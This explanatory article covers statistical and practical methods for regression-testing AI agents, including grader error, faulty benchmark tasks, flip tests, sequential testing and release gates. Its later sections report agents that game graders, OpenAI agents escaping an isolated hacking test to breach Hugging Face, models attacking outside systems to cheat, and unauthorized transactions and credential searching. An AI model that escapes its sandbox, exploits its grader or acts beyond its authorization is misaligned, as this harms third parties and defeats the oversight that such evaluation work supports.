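Specific instructions for each case seem to help the grader. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave the grader notes on what the agent had to achieve in each case, and reports a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 between the grader and a human. Those figures are probably too high, because the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a model and two people labelled the types of error in agents' traces. The model agreed with the people about as often as they agreed with each other (88.0% of decisions and a kappa of 0.54, compared with 86.8%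 and 0.47), but none of them identified the type of error very reliably.

A grader can also record a fault and still pass the trial. Zhang and colleagues studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automated gate passed all 100 conversations in one test batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. Across 220 conversations, the model grader wrote 114 notes about similar faults in the order confirmation or the cart. Its rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalization, so it filed 113 of those notes under brand voice.

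The gate's pass condition did not include the grading model's verdict on the rubric, so neither a correctly filed note nor a better grading model would have made a difference. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded check. The study covers one company and deliberately difficult conversations, so the miss rate may not apply elsewhere.

### What grader errors do to the score

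If p is the true pass rate, f the false-fail rate and g the false-pass rate, then on average:

observed pass rate = p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × g

Suppose the shop's grader has a false-fail rate of 4% and a false-pass rate of 10%, and the true pass rates are 60% for the old version and 94% for the new one:

- Old version: 0.60 × 0.96 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 61.6%
- New version: 0.94 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.10 = 90.8%

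The real gain of 34 points is measured as 29. When the false-pass and false-fail rates are the same for both versions, the measured gain is the real gain multiplied by 1 − f − g, which is 0.86 here. These errors matter more for the 30 regression cases, where the target is for all of them to pass. If each good trial has an independent 4% chance of a false fail, a version that handles all 30 correctly has a 71% chance of at least one recorded failure.

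The shop can reverse the calculation to estimate the true rate:

p = (observed pass rate − g) / (1 − f − g)

This is a version of the Rogan-Gladen estimator, a 1978 method designed for medical screening tests. Zhang and colleagues point out that it doesn't work when a gate flags no failures, as in their batch of 100 conversations, because there is nothing to scale up.

The correction also goes wrong if the grader's error rates differ between versions of the agent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites, but does not rerun, an earlier analysis of the *AgentRewardBench* data. In that analysis, three model graders recognized 84 to 88% of successful runs among the shortest third of traces, but only 18 to 48% among the longest third. Length may not be the cause, but a new version that takes more steps could get worse grades for equally good work.

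Suppose the shop's new version asks customers more questions, and the grader wrongly fails 20% of its good trials instead of 4%. Its observed pass rate drops to 75.8%. Correcting this with the old error rates gives 76.5%, which misses about half of the real gain. If a new version is instead no better than the old one but writes more convincing replies, the grader might pass 50% of its bad trials, which would raise the observed pass rate from 61.6% to 77.6%. An agent that exploits its grader could produce the same effect.

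Ameur and colleagues recommend having people label a random sample of each agent's traces, then using those labels to correct that agent's score. In their simulation of four agents, applying the same correction to every agent never ranked them correctly in 250 attempts. With random human audits, the average error in each agent's score was below 0.3 percentage points. The data were partly synthetic, so the simulation shows that audits can fix the problem but not how common it is.

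### When the case itself is faulty

A badly written condition can fail the same correct answer in every trial, and running more trials won't reveal the mistake. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, had several conditions like this. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. With corrected grading and a less constrained harness, the model scored 95%.

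The harness seems to account for most of that increase. According to the benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, the new harness used Claude Code, and manual scoring fixed a few grading errors. The leaderboard's results page for *Claude Code* lists Opus 4.5 at 78%, which suggests that about 36 points came from the harness and 17 from the corrected grading. Even 17 points would change many decisions about which version to release.

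Faulty conditions can also reward the wrong behaviour. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. The tasks told agents to reach a certain score but only counted a higher one as a pass, so models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it. If the shop used a case like that to choose between versions of its agent, it would favour the one that was worse at following instructions.

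OpenAI found many faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark built from the history of real software projects. It had recommended the benchmark in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It withdrew that advice in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Software engineers, five per task, identified 249 (34.1%) in a parallel review.

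OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The closer reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they would have missed any fault that the filter missed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set that judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Unsolvable is a narrower category than broken, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

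Many of the faults cause correct work to fail. Some tests require implementation details that the prompt never mentions, and some prompts omit requirements or point to the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI agents chose it for 4.1%. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, they must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests may be letting them pass, or they may be guessing or remembering details that the prompt left out.

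OpenAI says the tests were too strict partly because programmers wrote them to check one particular change, not every valid solution. The shop's engineers could easily make the same mistake by writing a condition with one repair in mind. If they fixed the coat failure by adding a check to the refund tool, they might require the tool to reject the request. A later version that reads the policy and never requests the refund would then fail. If they fixed the prompt instead, they might ban any call to the refund tool, and a version whose tool safely rejects the request would fail. A condition that requires only that the order shows no refund would accept both repairs.

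Anthropic recommends regularly reading the traces of failed trials to see whether the agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. The shop should also read some passing traces, because a condition that checks too little can pass bad runs, and reading only the failed traces would miss them.

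## Comparing two versions when results vary between runs

Even with a perfect grader, the shop's results will change from one run to the next. Suppose an agent passes each of the 50 cases 95% of the time. The chance that it passes all 50 in a run is 0.95^50, or 7.7%. About 12 of every 13 runs will therefore have at least one failure, even if nobody has changed the agent.

Comparing two single runs is no safer. If an agent passes each case 90% of the time, each case has a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) of passing in the first run and failing in the second. Over 50 cases, an average of 4.5 will flip from pass to fail, and another 4.5 from fail to pass. The total number of passes will stay around 45, but an engineer comparing the runs case by case will find four or five apparent regressions in an agent that hasn't changed.

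Most flips of this kind come from unstable cases. A case that the agent passes half the time has a 25% chance of a pass-to-fail flip, compared with about 5% for a case that it passes 95% of the time. The shop can measure its background level by running the old version twice and counting the flips between the two runs. If there are about as many flips between the old version and the new one, the flips alone are little evidence of a regression.

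### Requiring success in every trial

To find out how reliable the agent is on a case, engineers run several trials of it. Anthropic describes two ways to score them. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, which suits tools where one good attempt is enough. *pass^k* is the probability that all k trials succeed, which suits agents that customers expect to work every time. If the trials are independent and each has the same chance p of passing:

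pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 42% chance of passing all of three trials and a 98% chance of passing at least one.

pass^k exaggerates small differences in reliability. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time passes ten trials in a row 60% of the time, and one that succeeds 90% of the time does so only 35% of the time. The exaggeration doesn't make the difference any easier to prove, because it magnifies chance variation too.

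For a whole suite, engineers should calculate pass^k for each case and then average the results. Suppose one agent passes every case 75% of the time, while another passes half of the cases every time and the other half 50% of the time. Both have an average pass rate of 75%, but the average pass^3 is 42% for the first agent and 56% for the second. Some kinds of request always work for the second agent's customers, whereas every kind sometimes fails for the first agent's.

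Cubing an observed pass rate also slightly overestimates pass^3 on average. A better estimate is the share of all possible groups of three trials in which every trial passed. If six of eight trials pass, that is 20 of the 56 groups, or 36%, whereas cubing 75% gives 42%.

### Why an agent passes cases built from its own failures

Each case in the shop's suite exists because the agent failed once, and that failure may have been typical of the agent or unlucky. If the agent normally handles a request correctly nine times out of ten, the tenth customer's complaint becomes a case, and the unchanged agent will pass that case 90% of the time. A result picked for being unusually bad tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, which statisticians call regression to the mean (unrelated to regressions in software).

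The effect can be large. Suppose that an agent handles 1,000 requests, of which 950 are of kinds it gets right 90% of the time and 50 are of kinds it always gets wrong. It will fail about 95 of the first group and all 50 of the second. If the engineers turn these 145 failures into test cases and rerun the same agent on them, it will pass about 86, or 59%.

This is very close to the shop's result, in which the old version passes 30 of its 50 past failures. The engineers may have repaired some of those, but the agent could have reached 60% without any repairs. Comparing the new version's 47 passes with the 50 original failures would count all 47 as repairs.

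The remedy is to rerun the old version alongside the new one instead of relying on last month's logged results. Both should attempt the same cases, the same number of times, with the same grader. Bhardwaj lists several things that can spoil repeated trials. For example, a provider may reuse stored responses to identical requests, which makes the agent look more consistent than it is, or may update the model partway through the test. Mixing runs of the two versions in random order, over a short period, ensures that such changes affect both about equally.

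Regression to the mean also affects how the shop sorts its cases. In the example above, a suite of 50 would contain about 33 occasional failures and 17 permanent ones. One run would produce about 30 passes, and the engineers might label those as regression cases and the other 20 as open. If they ran the same agent again, about three of the regression cases would fail and about three of the open ones would pass, so it would look as though someone had broken three cases and fixed three others. The shop can avoid most of this by labelling a case only after several trials.

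### Testing whether flips are due to chance

Suppose the shop tries a different revision and runs each version once on the 50 cases. The old version passes 40 and the revision passes 33. Nine cases change from pass to fail, two change from fail to pass, and the other 39 have the same result with both versions.

An exact paired test, also known as the exact McNemar test, uses only the 11 flips. If the two versions are equally likely to pass each case, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other, so the 11 flips should behave like 11 tosses of a coin. The test works out how often the tosses would split at least as unevenly as nine to two:

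p = 2 × (1 + 11 + 55) / 2^11 = 0.065

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get no tails, one tail and two tails in 11 tosses, and the 2 in front allows for an uneven split in either direction. So an equally good revision that produced 11 flips would give a split at least this uneven 6.5% of the time.

That is slightly above the conventional limit of 5%, but it doesn't show that the revision is safe. The data still suggest that it is worse, and the engineers need more trials to find out. If they had decided beforehand to test only for a decline, they could drop the factor of 2 and get 3.3%, but they can't make that choice after seeing which way the flips went.

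Pairing the results by case makes the test more sensitive. Fisher's exact test treats the two sets of results as unrelated, and gives a p-value of about 0.18 for 40 out of 50 against 33 out of 50. Bhardwaj's regression check uses Fisher's test or a similar one. That is reasonable for repeated trials of a single case, because there is no natural way to pair the old version's trials with the new version's. When both versions run a suite once, it ignores useful information about how each case's result changed.

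Even the paired test has little power when only a handful of cases flip. Five pass-to-fail flips and none in the other direction give a p-value of 0.0625. If one of those five is the double-refund case, the engineers should run it many more times under both versions rather than wait for the whole suite to reach significance at the 5% level. They should leave the original flip out of the new count, because they chose the case for having failed and regression to the mean applies again.

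The shop's rise from 30 passes to 47 is much clearer. If the new version fixed 17 cases and broke none, the p-value is about 0.00002, and if it fixed 20 and broke three, it is about 0.0005. Luck alone is a poor explanation in both cases, although the calculation assumes the engineers didn't pick this version as the best of many. The test can't distinguish real repairs from refusals to pay or from rules that fit only the known cases.

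If the engineers run ten trials of each case, they have 500 results per version but still only 50 cases. They learn a lot about the coat case from its ten trials, but very little about boots. To draw a conclusion about refund requests in general, they should calculate the change in pass rate for each case and then run the statistical test on those 50 changes.

Machine-learning researchers, who call pass-to-fail flips "negative flips", measure them as a share of all cases:

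negative flip rate = pass-to-fail flips / all cases

If the shop's new version broke three cases, its negative flip rate is 3 out of 50, or 6%. Subtracting this rate from the equivalent rate for fail-to-pass flips gives the change in the overall pass rate. *AgentDevel* instead divides by the number of cases that used to pass, here 30, which gives 10%, so anyone comparing published figures needs to check which denominator they use. *Test Before You Deploy* credits Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) with showing that an update can improve a language model's average performance and still cause pass-to-fail flips.

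The negative flip rate works well for an image classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image, because two runs of the same classifier have a rate of zero. If an agent passes each case 90% of the time, two runs of the same version have a rate of about 9%. An agent's negative flip rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate from running the old version twice.

### How many trials a comparison needs

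Bhardwaj gives a standard formula for the number of trials each version needs:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)] / δ²

The two z values depend on how often the team will accept a false alarm or a missed regression, and δ is again the smallest fall that matters. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, the squared term is about 7.85. Detecting a fall from 95% to 75% on one case then takes about 50 trials per version, a fall to 85% takes about 140, and a fall to 90% takes about 430.

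Running 140 trials of all 50 cases under both versions would take 14,000 runs. At Bhardwaj's estimate of $5 to $15 for a complex run with a leading model, that would cost $70,000 to $210,000. Simple agents are much cheaper to test, and Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 trials. Either way, the shop will get more from its budget by running a few trials of every case and spending the rest on more trials of cases that flip or where a failure could do serious harm.

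A short run of successes also proves little about the failure rate. If the double-refund case passes 30 trials out of 30, the shop can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 10%. An agent that fails one time in ten would get through 30 trials without a failure about 4% of the time. To lower that limit to 1%, the shop would need about 300 passes in a row.

AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's testing framework, handles small samples by adding a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. Suppose a team requires an agent to pass at least 85% of the time, and it passes 45 trials out of 50. The observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the true rate could be above or below 85% and the verdict is inconclusive. With 90 passes out of 100, the lower end of the interval is still only 83%. With 180 out of 200, it is just above 85%, and the agent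 passes.

When AgentAssay compares two versions, it reports a regression only if the fall is statistically significant and at least as large as δ. It reports a pass only if it finds no significant fall and had enough trials to detect one. Without that last condition, a team could pass any version by running very few trials.

Testing every case separately also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of 50 tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an unchanged agent has a 92% chance of triggering at least one. AgentAssay therefore applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/50, the next smallest with 0.05/49, and so on. This limits the chance of any false alarm across the suite to 5%, but the team then needs much stronger evidence, and so more trials, to call a case a regression.

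### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

A team can save trials by stopping once the result is obvious. But testing after every batch and stopping at the first p-value below 5% raises the overall false-alarm rate above 5%, because each test is another chance for a false alarm. With five evenly spaced tests, the rate is about 14%.

AgentAssay, released in March 2026, uses a method designed for repeated checking, the sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the shop wants to know whether the agent still passes the coat case 90% of the time or has fallen to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the fall. The test keeps a running score that starts at zero:

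- Each pass adds ln(0.80/0.90), or −0.12.
- Each failure adds ln(0.20/0.10), or +0.69.
- At −2.25, the test stops and accepts the agent.
- At +2.89, it stops and reports a fall.

A failure moves the score about six times as far as a pass, because failures are twice as likely at an 80% pass rate as at 90%, while passes are only slightly less likely. The test ends after 20 trials if the agent passes them all and after five if it fails them all. If the true pass rate is either 90% or 80%, the test takes about 54 trials on average. It takes longest when the true rate is between the two, with an average of about 80 trials at 85%, so a team needs to set a maximum number of trials.

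In Bhardwaj's worked example for these settings, the sequential test takes an average of 52 trials for a sound agent and 34 for one whose performance has dropped, compared with 109 for a fixed-length test. The formulas in the same report give about 54, 54 and 190. The 190 comes from a formula for comparing two versions, but the sequential test compares one version with a fixed standard. A fixed-length test for that comparison needs about 100 trials, so the sequential test would realistically save about half.

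The saving was larger in the experiments, at 78% (22 trials instead of 100). They covered four models in three settings (online shopping, customer support and writing code), and the agents passed every trial. The test therefore always stopped at the same point, and the 78% is the saving for an agent that never fails. It doesn't show how quickly the test catches a regression, because the experiments didn't include any. Bhardwaj says that experiments with deliberate regressions are in preparation. The trials were also short, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens depending on the model, so they may not represent agents that work through dozens of steps.

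AgentAssay also reduces each trace to a "fingerprint", a short list of numbers describing features such as its length and tool use, and checks whether the fingerprints have changed. In the experiments, this check detected 86% of behavioural changes, while pass rates detected none. But the agents kept passing throughout, so these changes were not evidence that they worked worse. A changed fingerprint is still a good reason to read some traces.

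The largest saving Bhardwaj claims is 100%, from analysing stored traces instead of running the agent. This can't apply to a new version, as Bhardwaj acknowledges, because it has no stored traces. A team could halve the cost by reusing the old version's traces and running only the new version, but it would lose the protection of running both side by side.

### Regressions that the average hides

Suppose 40 of the shop's cases involve late returns and ten involve damaged parcels. A new version passes 36 of the late-return cases, up from 30, but only five of the damaged-parcel cases, down from nine. The total rises from 39 to 41, so the manager sees an improvement, even though customers with damaged parcels get worse service.

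*CASPER*, published in August 2026, describes a way to find such groups automatically. Its developers tested it on a simple coding agent with 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The method takes the old version's traces and measures ten features of how the agent worked, such as how much of its time it spent testing and whether it edited the same files as the accepted fix. A search algorithm then sorts the tasks into groups in which the agent behaved similarly and either mostly succeeded or mostly failed. After a change, the new version attempts one to four tasks from each group, and a statistical model uses the results to rank the groups by how likely the agent is to have got worse at them.

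The developers also ran every task under both versions, which shows how often an average hid a decline:

| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
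| Tool calls in place of text commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The last change let the agent solve 123 more tasks, but a fifth of the groups still got worse.

Some of these declines are probably noise. The groups contain between five and 19 tasks, a single extra failure counts as a decline, and *CASPER* reports no repeat runs of the same version. The developers set the temperature to zero, which reduces variation but doesn't remove it. The way they formed the groups also makes false declines more likely, because in a group where the old version passed every task, an unchanged agent can only match that result or do worse. If the agent passes each task 95% of the time, it has a 40% chance of appearing to decline in a group of ten.

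The ranking did better than a random order in every comparison. It scored 8% to 49% better on a standard measure of how early the declining groups appear in the list, and running more tasks from each group usually helped. But a random order is an easy baseline to beat, and the developers didn't compare the method with sorting the groups by new failures among the tasks they had run. They also tested the method on lists in which half the groups had declined, a much higher share than the seven in 52 for the Claude update.

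A team can also look for hidden declines by measuring each kind of error separately. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of models that write Python code, generating ten answers to every problem. On 164 short programming problems, GPT-4o's share of incorrect answers was about four percentage points lower than GPT-3.5-turbo's, but its share of answers with missing imports or declarations, meaning code that uses something it never loaded or defined, was about 11 points higher. On 1,140 more practical problems, GPT-4o's share with missing imports or declarations was 52 points higher, and its share of incorrect answers was 12 points higher.

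GPT-4o-mini made fewer mistakes than GPT-4o on both sets, but its code ran significantly more slowly on 80% of the short problems. Abbassi and colleagues call this an 80% decline in performance, but 80% is the share of problems affected, not the amount of time lost. All of these models are now old, and they were answering single questions, not acting as agents. The results still show that a more accurate model can write code that is worse in another respect, which a team will notice only by measuring it separately.

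*Test Before You Deploy* found a similar pattern across seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. The researchers wrote 25 prompts covering authentication, data validation and structured output, ran each three to five times, and checked the answers mostly by hand. Authentication and database functions stayed stable between models, while tasks that required JSON, a strict data format, often broke. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python.

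The paper gives no failure rates, and its small samples are better evidence that something broke than that it stayed stable. One answer in the wrong programming language proves that a model can make that mistake, but five correct answers in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. The shop's ten damaged-parcel cases are also a small sample. If four of them flip from pass to fail and none flips back, the p-value is 0.125. Dividing a suite into groups shows engineers where to look, but they will usually need more trials within a group to confirm an apparent change there.

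## Using the suite to block releases and guide changes

Once the shop knows which flips are real, its engineers can block a version that does badly, use the failed cases to decide what to change in the prompt or harness, or turn the cases into training data for the model.

### Blocking, editing and training

A release gate is a rule that blocks a new version unless its results on the suite meet stated conditions. The gate can't repair faults, and if it rejects a version, customers keep using the old one with its existing faults.

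Editing the prompt or harness changes how the agent behaves. After reading the trace of the coat case, the engineers might add a sentence about the 30-day limit to the system prompt, or a date check to the refund tool. The check works whatever the model does, even if it ignores the sentence in the prompt. Neither change would help with something the model can't do at all, such as reading a badly blurred receipt.

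Training changes the model itself, so it can correct habits that persist despite clear instructions. The shop would need many examples of late returns handled correctly and a model it can train. Many companies rent their models and can do little or no training on them. The shop would also have to repeat the training whenever it switched models, whereas a date check in the refund tool would carry over.

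Figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) allow a rough comparison of instructions and training. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace software, with ambiguous requests designed to cause mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% when the model received written rules on when to ask for approval. The newer GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had trained to take care over consequential actions, had a rate of 6.8% without the rules and 4.3% with them. The two models differ in other ways, so this training may not explain the whole gap.

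Using a case to edit or train the agent also limits what that case can show later. If the engineers used the coat case to edit the agent, a pass still shows that the original mistake hasn't recurred, but it is weak evidence that the agent handles late returns correctly in general. OpenAI measures both separately. On ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, it checks whether a new model repeats that error and whether it makes any error at all.

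A case stays informative for longer if it is used only to gate releases. Engineers who learn only that the gate rejected their version have almost nothing to fit the agent to. The cases still become less informative if the engineers submit enough versions. If they try 20, each with a true pass rate of 80%, the best will pass about 45 of the 50 cases by luck. Reading the failed traces makes the cases less informative much faster, because the engineers will then edit the agent to suit them.

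OpenAI has kept some of its tests out of training. In July 2026, its agents broke out of an isolated test of their hacking ability and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test in which an agent faces a very hard hacking problem and can cheat by attacking a nearby system outside the task. OpenAI penalizes cheating in general during training but built no training exercises to match this test. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the other system 55.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

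That result would mean much less if Astra had been trained on the test, but it covers only one kind of opportunity to misbehave. The UK's AI Security Institute simulated another, in which an agent appears to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in two of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

### AgentDevel's procedure

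Zhang's AgentDevel combines a gate with automated editing and leaves the model unchanged. Each round has seven steps:

1. The current agent attempts every case in a development set, and the system saves the traces.
2. Code grades the trials where it can, for example with unit tests or format checks.
3. A separate model, the critic, describes the symptoms of each failure, such as a missing step or an invalid tool call. It also decides whether a trial passed if no code can.
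4. The system writes and runs a script that counts the symptoms, looks for what tends to trigger them and picks out examples.
5. It uses the script's report to produce one new version, called the release candidate, and records which symptoms the changes should fix.
6. The candidate attempts the same cases, and the system lists the flips.
7. The gate either makes the candidate the next official version or discards it.

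The critic receives the traces and grading rules but not the agent's prompt or code. It reports visible defects without suggesting causes or repairs. At the shop, it might report "paid without checking the date" for both the coat and the boots, and the candidate might add a date check to the refund tool.

In symbols, the gate's two flip rates are:

ρ_P2F = |P2F| / (N_pass + ε)

ρ_F2P = |F2P| / (N_fail + ε)

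|P2F| and |F2P| are the numbers of pass-to-fail and fail-to-pass flips, N_pass and N_fail are the numbers of cases that the old version passed and failed, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The gate also considers whether the fixes match the symptoms that the candidate was meant to address.

The rounds stop when the candidates fix few cases, regressions keep rising, the gate rejects several candidates, or the gains come from fewer and fewer cases. The final version runs on a separate set of test cases only after the rounds stop, and only once.

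Zhang ran the method on four benchmarks, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout:

| Benchmark | Type of work | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Repairing software | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| WebArena | Using websites | 17.0% | 35.5% |
| StableToolBench | Using tools | 54.0% | 73.5% |

The model stayed the same, so the gains must have come from changes to the prompt, code and tools. But the first version left a lot of room for improvement. Even the final score of 30.0% on SWE-bench Verified is below the 33.2% that Zhang lists for an older model, GPT-4o, in a different harness.

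In a log of 11 rounds on StableToolBench, the gate accepted eight candidates, each of which fixed between five and 38 cases and broke between two and five. It rejected the candidate in round 3, which fixed 42 cases and broke 28. A gate based only on the total score would have accepted that candidate, because it passed 14 more cases than the version before it. The next candidate, which the gate accepted, fixed 25 cases and broke three. The other two rejected candidates broke more cases than they fixed, so a gate based only on the total score would have rejected them too.

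### What happened without the gate

Zhang also ran AgentDevel on WebArena with parts of it removed:

| Setup | Fixes | Regressions | Pass rate on development cases | Score on test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 214 | 18 | 78.5% | 34.2% |
| No flip gate | 230 | 95 | 81.0% | 35.0% |
| No diagnostic scripts | 150 | 22 | 74.0% | 31.8% |
| Critic sees the agent's design | 205 | 40 | 83.5% | 32.5% |

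Without the gate, the pass-to-fail rate rose from 3.1% to 14.8%. Four of the versions released without the gate exceeded Zhang's limit for regressions, and none did with it.

This difference is partly built into the measurement, because the counts cover only released versions and the gate discards candidates with many regressions. A stronger test would count regressions on cases that the gate had never used. Zhang reports only an overall score for the test cases. The version built without the gate scored 0.8 points higher, which is probably too small a difference to matter. The experiment therefore shows only that the gate reduced regressions on the cases it checked.

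The numbers are also hard to reconcile. All four setups started from the same agent and the same cases, so the one with the most fixes net of regressions should have ended with the highest pass rate on those cases. The full method had 196 more fixes than regressions and the version without the gate had 135 more, yet the version without the gate finished 2.5 points higher. Zhang may have counted flips differently, but the description doesn't explain the discrepancy. Zhang also argues that AgentDevel causes fewer regressions than methods in which agents revise themselves or compete with many variants, but did not run those methods.

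A larger problem is that the gate checks each candidate on the cases that guided the edit. With the full method, the final agent passed 78.5% of the development cases but only 34.2% of the test cases. Zhang doesn't give the first version's pass rate on the development cases, so those cases may have been easier. Still, a gap of 44 points suggests that many of the repairs fit only the cases that prompted them. The gate's count of fixes is less reliable than its count of regressions, because the edits target the failures it counts as fixed. But the regression count also becomes less reliable over many rounds, as the gate will tend to select versions that happen to pass the known cases.

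Zhang leaves each team to set its own thresholds. The log shows no consistent threshold either, since the gate accepted a candidate with a pass-to-fail rate of 0.7% in round 2 and rejected one with 0.4% in round 11. A team that copies the method should write its rule before it sees a candidate's results. Otherwise, people who want to release a version can easily find reasons to excuse its regressions.

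### Choosing a rule for the refund agent

Suppose the shop's new version fixes 18 of the 20 failing cases and breaks one of the 30 passing ones, which also gives 47 out of 50. Its fail-to-pass rate is 90% and its pass-to-fail rate is 3.3%.

A strict gate blocks any version that fails a regression case. This rule is easy to explain and hard to dispute, but it will often block versions that are no worse than the current one. If an unchanged agent passes each of 30 cases 99% of the time, it has a 26% chance of failing at least one. A first failure should therefore trigger repeat trials, and only a confirmed decline should block the release.

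A tolerant gate might allow one failure among the 30. The same unchanged agent would then fail the gate only about 4% of the time, but a version that always fails one of the cases would pass 75% of the time. Losses can also add up, because a gate that compares each version only with the previous one could let one more case break in every release. In Zhang's log, the eight accepted candidates broke 25 cases between them, although later versions may have repaired some. The shop can prevent this slow decline by also comparing each candidate with a fixed earlier version.

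Neither gate depends on which case broke. If the new version no longer says how long a refund takes to arrive, the shop should probably release it and fix the wording later, but if it pays some customers twice, the shop should block it, even though it fixed 18 other cases. The agent could repeat the double payment many times before anyone noticed, and the shop might never recover the money.

The shop could build this judgement into the gate by weighting each case. Suppose a badly worded reply counts as 1 point and a double payment as 25. If all 18 fixes were to badly worded replies, the new version would be 17 points ahead after breaking one other reply, but 7 points behind after introducing a double payment. With 26 such fixes, however, it would pass despite the double payment. The shop can prevent this by blocking any version that fails one of the most serious cases, and using weights or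 a small tolerance for the rest.

Zhou divides the risks of language-model features in regulated software into six categories: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse. The list can help a team notice what its suite is missing, but it doesn't rank failures by severity. For example, a missing document and a wrong date for a clinical visit are both factual errors, but one could do far more harm than the other.

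OpenAI grades severity directly, on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In a simulation based on 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI employees, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, which a release gate based on the overall number of flags would miss.

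While a release is blocked, the old version keeps making the 18 mistakes that the new one fixes. The shop's engineers can keep the 18 repairs, change the refund tool to reject any payment above what the shop owes on the order, and run the suite again. If they don't know which edit caused the double payment, they can test the edits separately. This is harder with AgentDevel, which bundles all the changes in a round into one candidate and accepts or discards them together.

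### When to retire a case

A long record of passes is a reason to retire a case from a capability evaluation, but not from a regression evaluation. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads) because recent models scored at or near the maximum on them. It also introduced a harder set of conversations based on production data after models neared the maximum score on its earlier tests.

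OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), by contrast, describes regression tests that check Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules. If such cases become too expensive to run after every change, a team can run the less serious ones weekly instead of deleting them.

The shop should retire a regression case when the behaviour it requires is no longer correct. If the returns period changes from 30 days to 60, a new version of the agent that correctly refunds the coat after 45 days would fail the old case. The engineers can also remove duplicates and any faulty cases they can't repair. If they move a rule into the refund tool, an ordinary software test of the tool can replace many of the agent trials, although the agent still has to explain the result to the customer correctly.

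Retiring a case makes the gate easier to pass, so engineers shouldn't do it just because the case is blocking a release they want. They should record the reason and have someone who isn't waiting for the release approve the retirement.

### Cases that conflict

Two cases contradict each other if they apply different rules to the same situation, for example if one counts the 30 days from purchase and the other from delivery. Each case can be solved under its own rule, so the contradiction may not show until an agent that consistently follows one rule fails the other case. Editing the agent can't fix this, so the shop has to correct one of the cases.

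More often, two cases are compatible but push the agent toward opposite behaviors. An agent that asks for approval too often wastes customers' time, and one that asks too rarely may spend their money without permission, so a suite needs cases for both faults. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for unnecessary requests for confirmation, a fault it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, but its rules for GPT-6 Astra require the model to ask before making certain purchases or sending certain messages.

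### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced a conflict of this kind in September 2026, when it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorized scope and on reporting its work to the user. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

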